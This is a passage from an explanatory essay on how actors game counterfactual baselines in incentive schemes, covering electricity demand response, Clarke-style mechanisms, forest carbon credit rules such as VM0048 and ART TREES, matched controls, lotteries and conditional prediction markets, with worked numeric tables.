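An actor rewarded for the difference between the outcome and the baseline can earn as much by making the baseline one unit worse as by making the outcome one unit better, so it has a reason to do whichever is easier.

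Both situations can arise for the same electricity customer. Ellman and Xiao, in *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, study a baseline that averages the customer's recent use but excludes days on which the company asks for a reduction. They prove that on those days the customer does best by considering only that day's rebate, as if the baseline were fixed. The incentive to waste power arises only on the other days.

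The principle doesn't make a baseline accurate, since a funder could satisfy it by choosing b at random. It also assumes that someone other than the actor measures V, and it doesn't address who chooses to take part.

### A price that other people set

The economist Edward Clarke used the principle in 1971 to get honest answers from people who have to make a decision together. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and each person pays whatever their presence costs the others. Suppose A values option X at 30, while B and C value option Y at 10 and 15. X wins by 30 to 25. Without A, B and C would have had Y, worth 25 to them, but with A they get nothing, so A pays 25 and comes out 5 ahead. B and C pay nothing, because X would have won without either of them.

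A's gain of 5 equals A's impact on the group, whose total value is 30 with A and would have been 25 without A. The baseline of 25 depends only on B's and C's reports, so A cannot change it.

| What A reports for X | Winner | A pays | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Y | 0 | 0 |
| 30 (the truth) | X | 25 | 5 |
| 100 | X | 25 | 5 |

A gains nothing by exaggerating here, and exaggerating would have left A 5 worse off if X had really been worth only 20. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) proves the general result for auctions in which suppliers bid to sell. Each bidder does best by telling the truth whatever the others do, and Clarke's choice of baseline ensures that no honest bidder loses by taking part.

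B and C can defeat the mechanism if they work together. If each claims to value Y at 31, Y wins by 62 to 30. Y would still have won on C's claim alone, so B doesn't change the outcome and pays nothing. The same is true of C. The group gets an option worth 25 instead of one worth 30.

One person can do this under two names. Suppose D values Y at 25 and is A's only opponent. Under one name, D can win only by claiming more than 30, and would then pay 30 for something worth 25. But if D enters under two names and claims 31 under each, D wins and pays nothing. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) describes an electricity market in which a supplier that enters under two names collects $600 under each.

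The danger from false names and collusion depends on the setting. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, note that false names are useless in the standard single-item auction but can help once there are two identical items for sale. Collusion does substantial damage only when the colluding group is large, according to *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025), but B and C already make up two of the three participants in the example. No one should expect a rule to withstand every possible group. A funder who sets each forest owner's baseline from the neighbours' losses is also vulnerable to collusion if the neighbours are friends.

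### One baseline for a whole state or country

Under VM0048, Verra's new method for forest projects, developers no longer predict forest loss themselves. According to Verra's *Activity Data Availability*, contractors measure how much forest a whole state or country lost over roughly ten years and map which of its forests are most at risk, and other specialists review their work. Verra extends the past yearly rate into the future, and each project receives the share of the predicted loss that the map assigns to its land. If a state was losing 10,000 hectares a year and the map puts 2% of the risk in one project's forest, the project's baseline is 200 hectares a year. Because all the shares are parts of a single total, one project can't have a larger share unless other land has a smaller one.

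This should reduce the number of credits considerably. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, estimates that 15 Brazilian projects would earn about 40% fewer credits on average, and some at least 90% fewer. Pankhurst's 2025 master's thesis, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, applied the method retrospectively to projects in Colombia. The new baselines were on average 80% more conservative than the old ones, and the predicted savings were close to independent estimates made after the fact. But both studies are calculations about existing projects, so they can't show how developers will behave once they know the rule. Verra had not yet issued credits under it when Calyx Global wrote in April 2026.

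Some developers have already found that they can delay using the new maps by asking for verification within six months of their release. Calyx Global reports that only three of five Peruvian projects seeking verification would use the new maps, and that probably none of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia would. Developers also still measure the deforestation inside their own projects and choose the figure for how much carbon a hectare holds, so they can exaggerate the saving without changing the predicted loss. The maps can assign the same risk to a well-guarded reserve as to unprotected forest beside it, which gives developers a reason to look for land that is safer than the maps indicate. Verra publishes free versions of the maps so that developers can judge whether a project is feasible, but they can also use them to see how generous a baseline would be before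 they join.

ART, a standard-setting body, credits whole countries and provinces under rules called TREES. The baseline is their average emissions over the previous five years, as ICVCM's *Board Observations REDD Removals* (2026) explains. A government can't pick a convenient forest for comparison, but an average of past years is too high whenever deforestation is already falling. Suppose a province's annual emissions fell steadily from 190 units to 100 over ten years and would fall to 90 next year without any new policy. The five-year average is 120, so the province would earn 30 credits without changing anything. With a ten-year average of 145, it would earn 55. Gamarra (2026) notes that the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which also pays for reduced deforestation, normally requires ten years.

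Something like this may have happened in the Indonesian province of East Kalimantan, one of the first to receive payments for reducing deforestation. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (Chervier, Nofyanza and colleagues, 2026) compared the province with a synthetic control built from other provinces and found no statistically significant effect between 2019 and 2024. Deforestation had fallen across Indonesia, probably because of national reforms. A second method, which didn't compare East Kalimantan with other provinces, did find reductions in the early years. The programme may have helped, but the fall in deforestation is poor evidence of how much.

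A baseline built from a government's own past also fails the independence test. ART (2025) says it updates the baseline regularly and never lets it rise, so a government can't earn a higher one later by clearing more forest. But the government can still keep its baseline from falling. Suppose a province takes part for five years, after which its new baseline is the average of those five. Emitting one unit less this year earns one credit now but lowers the next baseline by a fifth of a unit, which loses the province one credit over the following five years, so all it gains is earlier payment. In *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration*, Banerjee, Franks and colleagues (2026) call this a ratchet effect and warn that countries deliberately do worse now to avoid tougher targets later.

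The province could also take its credits and leave before the new baseline applies. Oeko-Institut's *Inputs to ART TREES 3.0 consultation* points out that the draft of the next version requires a minimum period of participation, 20 years, only for credits that airlines can use under an international scheme. Banerjee and colleagues would remove the ratchet by giving every country the same reference level. A country's own record would no longer set its baseline, but the fund would have to pay some countries for keeping forest that nobody was threatening.

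TREES treats countries with a lot of forest and little deforestation differently, because a past average leaves them almost nothing to earn. *Crooked Carbon Business*, by reddmonitor, a critic of forest credits, reports that these countries can add an extra amount to the average, and that Guyana's programme produced 7.1 million credits in 2021 and 8.7 million in 2022. The extra amount is a guess about future danger to the forest, so it brings back a weakness of the old project baselines. ICVCM, which runs a quality label for carbon credits, has asked for changes before it will approve these credits. Sylvera's *Rethinking HFLD baselines* reports that the changes would require countries to show that their past emissions materially understate the true baseline, and auditors to check the inputs independently.

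### Waiting to see what happened elsewhere

An ex post baseline avoids the forecast. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, tested how much this helps. They chose 27 areas of tropical forest that had no project, treated each as if a project had begun there in 2011, and estimated how much forest it would lose by 2021. Since no project existed, any gap between the estimate and the real loss was an error in the method. Three methods that forecast from earlier data had average errors of 0.77 to 0.90 percentage points a year, compared with 0.48 for the ex post method, which measured what happened on matched land over the same decade.

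The forecasts were too low on average, unlike the developers' own, which suggests that over-crediting wasn't just due to the difficulty of predicting deforestation. The matched land also gave a biased baseline. It lost about 0.3 percentage points more forest a year than the areas it stood in for, so a project that did nothing would have earned credits. This bias is larger than the median saving of 0.18% a year that Swinfield and colleagues found by matching in 17 real projects. If the same bias affected those projects, they achieved even less than the independent estimates suggest.

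Forecasts also become outdated as the threats to forests change. Fire accounted for 42% of global tree cover loss in 2025, more than twice as much as twenty years earlier, according to *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026). A baseline that a developer fixed in 2012 would have missed most of that change, but one measured on matched land would reflect it, because that land burns in the same dry years as the project.

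A developer would find it hard to sabotage comparison plots scattered across a country, especially without knowing which ones an evaluator will choose. But loggers displaced by the project may move to those plots, and the developer may know that its forest is safe for reasons that maps don't show. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023) adds that a long project may run out of suitable comparison land. Sellers also dislike not knowing how many credits they will receive. Swinfield and colleagues answer that developers already have to wait for their own forests to be measured before they receive credits, and that buyers can reduce the uncertainty by buying from several projects.

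An evaluator who chooses the method after seeing the results can still favour one side. To prevent this, a funder can register the data, the matching variables and the formula in advance, so that only the calculation remains. The funder should also choose the method, because an applicant could register a generous one. A trial like Rau and colleagues' can help the funder choose, because a method that awards many credits to forests without projects is plainly unsuitable. The register also has to be public, or an applicant could file several plans and reveal only the one that worked out best.

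A lottery removes systematic differences between enrolled forests and the forests they are compared with, including differences that no map records. Suppose 40 owners apply for a scheme, the funder draws 20 of them, and the average loss in the other 20 forests becomes the baseline. If many owners applied because their forests were safe, such forests will be about as common among the losers as among the winners, so the baseline will be low and doing nothing will earn nothing on average. Swinfield and colleagues agree that random enrolment would avoid systematic bias. The baseline is fair to the winners only as a group, since an owner with an unusually threatened forest will appear to have failed. Owners can still cheat after the draw by moving their logging to the losers' land or by dropping out when their results are bad, so the funder has to watch for displaced logging and count every owner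 it drew.

### Asking the actor and checking at random

Electricity companies can base a customer's baseline on what similar customers use. But many methods then scale it by the customer's own use shortly before the period when the customer is paid to cut back. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) shows that this adjustment brings back the incentive to waste power.

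A company can instead ask customers for their baselines and make lying expensive. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) proposes that when power is scarce, the company should choose some customers at random, pay them for every unit they use below their reported baseline, and fine the others for every unit they use below theirs.

Suppose the reward is $0.50 a unit, power costs $0.10, and each customer has a one-in-ten chance of a call. A customer who overstates the baseline by one unit gains $0.50 a tenth of the time, or $0.05 on average. The rest of the time, the customer has to waste a unit to match the report or pay a fine at least as large. That costs $0.10 nine times in ten, or $0.09 on average, so the lie loses $0.04. If the reward is p, the price of power is r and the chance of a call is α, overstating doesn't pay as long as

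αp ≤ (1 − α)r, or α ≤ r/(p + r)

At these prices, the limit is one in six. Customers don't gain by understating either, because it only reduces their reward. The customer's report sets the baseline, so this rule breaks the independence principle and relies on the risk of a fine instead. It is also expensive to run, because a company that calls one customer in ten needs ten times as many customers as it will use.

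The proof assumes that power beyond a customer's normal use is worth nothing to that customer. *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (2022) notes that the earlier designs closest to its own all rely on simplified valuations of this kind. In reality, a little more air conditioning is worth almost what it costs, so a small overstatement is nearly free. With more realistic preferences, Muthirayan and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the average overstatement is

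(d + λ) × αp/(1 − α)

Here d measures how strongly the customer's use responds to price, and λ is smaller when fines are harsher. Even the harshest fine leaves the part that depends on d, but calling each customer less often shrinks the whole expression. In the paper's example, customers overstated by only 0.001 to 0.003 kilowatt-hours. Honest customers with unpredictable habits would sometimes pay fines too, and might refuse to join. The company can forgive small errors to keep them, but this can increase the overstatement by up to the amount forgiven. These results come from proofs and simulations, so they don't show how real customers would respond.

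### Markets in what would have happened

A *conditional prediction market* lets people make bets on an outcome that count only if somebody takes a certain action. Before the health authority decides whether to open its clinic, traders could trade two contracts, each paying £1 for every death in the town next year. One counts only if the clinic opens and the other only if it doesn't. The organisers refund all trades in the contract whose condition fails. If the price settles at £80 for the first contract and £90 for the second, traders expect the clinic to save 10 lives.

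The authority doesn't set these prices, and anyone who thinks one is wrong can make money by correcting it. But correcting a price is only worthwhile if the contract has a reasonable chance of counting. Suppose everyone is 99% sure that the clinic will open, and its operator buys 1,000 no-clinic contracts at £110, £20 more than each is worth. The operator would lose £20,000 if the clinic didn't open, but the expected loss is only £200. Whoever sells those contracts expects to make only £200 and has to tie up a lot of money to do it. The baseline is therefore cheapest to manipulate when the action is almost certain.

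A price can also mislead when nobody has manipulated it. If the most likely reason for not opening the clinic is that the town has run out of money, traders will expect the lack of money to cause extra deaths too, and the market will exaggerate the clinic's effect. An authority with many towns could avoid both problems by using a lottery to decide whether some of them get a clinic. The no-clinic contracts would then sometimes count, and the reason for not opening a clinic would have nothing to do with money. With only one town, nobody can test the price of the option not taken. The best available evidence is the traders' record on other questions, which has the same limits as the record of Tetlock's forecasters.

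### Reporting against several baselines

When people can't agree on a baseline, an outsider can choose a few and require everyone to report results against each one. The clinic's operator would have to publish the shortfall of 10 along with the 20 lives saved. An AI developer could report a model's risk against both 2023's technology and its rivals' current models.

The operator could still put its favourite figure in the headline or lobby over what goes on the list. A funder would also still have to decide which figure to pay for. The Senate had two scores of the 2025 tax bill, and the Budget Committee's chairman could still choose which one counted.

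### Ten regions with the same baseline

Even a baseline that no one can influence is open to adverse selection, as with the three forest owners who each received a baseline of 100 hectares. To compare remedies, suppose that without any scheme, five regions would each lose 80 units of forest a year and five others would each lose 120. The body that sets the baselines can't tell the two groups apart, so it assigns every region a baseline of 100, which is correct on average. If all ten join and change nothing, the five safer regions each lose 20 units less than their baseline and the other five each lose 20 more, so the errors cancel as long as the scheme counts both. If only the five safer regions join, they earn 100 credits a year without reducing their forest loss.

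Suppose each region could reduce its loss by up to 30 units for $4 a unit, and credits sell for $10 each. A safer region that cuts its loss from 80 to 50 earns 50 credits, or $500, for work that costs $120. A more threatened region that cuts its loss from 120 to 90 earns only $100 for the same work, so it stays out.

| Baseline and price | Who joins | Credits | Real saving | Excess credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
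| 100 each, $10 a credit | Safer five | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 100 each, $5 a credit | Safer five | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 100 each, $3 a credit | Safer five | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 each, $10 a credit | Safer five | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 110 each, $10 a credit | All ten | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 1,000 for all ten together, $10 a credit | All ten | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Paying less for doubtful credits, as cautious buyers often do, doesn't remove any false credits in this example. A large enough discount makes matters worse because real work costs money, so sellers stop doing it before they stop collecting credits for doing nothing. Using a more general model, *Bigger is Better* (van Benthem and Kerr, 2011) concludes that discounts can't reduce the share of false credits, while stricter baselines generally can. Discounts do save the buyer money. A different kind of discount, issuing fewer credits for each unit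 of claimed saving, could make the total match the real saving, but only if someone knew how large the excess was.

A strict baseline of 80 removes the false credits in this example, but it leaves out the regions that would lose the most forest. A generous baseline of 110 includes them and doubles the real saving, though the buyer must pay for 400 credits. Enrolling all ten regions together, as a national government could, works best because the errors in their separate baselines offset one another. Van Benthem and Kerr also find that larger schemes work better. But adverse selection can return among countries if those that join already expect deforestation to fall.

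Landowners can also select which parts of a single property to enrol. NBER's *Designing Cost-Effective Forest Conservation Programs* describes an owner of 20 hectares who plans to clear four of them. She can enrol the other 16, collect payment for protecting them, and still clear the four. If the scheme requires her to enrol all 20 or none, she can't be paid without changing her plans. Selection is rarely this complete in practice. Jack and Jayachandran (2018) point out in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs* that the hassle and cost of signing up also affect who enrols, so some owners who would have kept their forests anyway never apply.

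### Which rule fits which case?

The best choice depends mainly on how many comparable cases there are.

| Situation | Suitable rules | Main ways left to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases, such as forest plots, towns or electricity customers | A lottery if the funder can turn some applicants away, or matched controls with a method registered in advance if it can't; self-reports with random checks where the funder can call on the same people repeatedly | Shifting harm to the comparison group; dropping out after bad results; joining because of private knowledge |
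| A few cases, such as provinces or countries | A baseline that an outside body sets for the whole jurisdiction and checks afterwards against a synthetic control; strict levels and long minimum terms | Joining or leaving at a convenient time; holding back improvement to keep the next baseline high; lobbying the outside body |
| One unrepeatable event, such as a pandemic or the founding of a company | Forecasts for both choices, recorded before the decision; conditional markets while the decision is still uncertain; reports against several fixed baselines, with no payment tied to any of them | Distorting a forecast or price that nobody will ever test; putting only the best figure in the headline |
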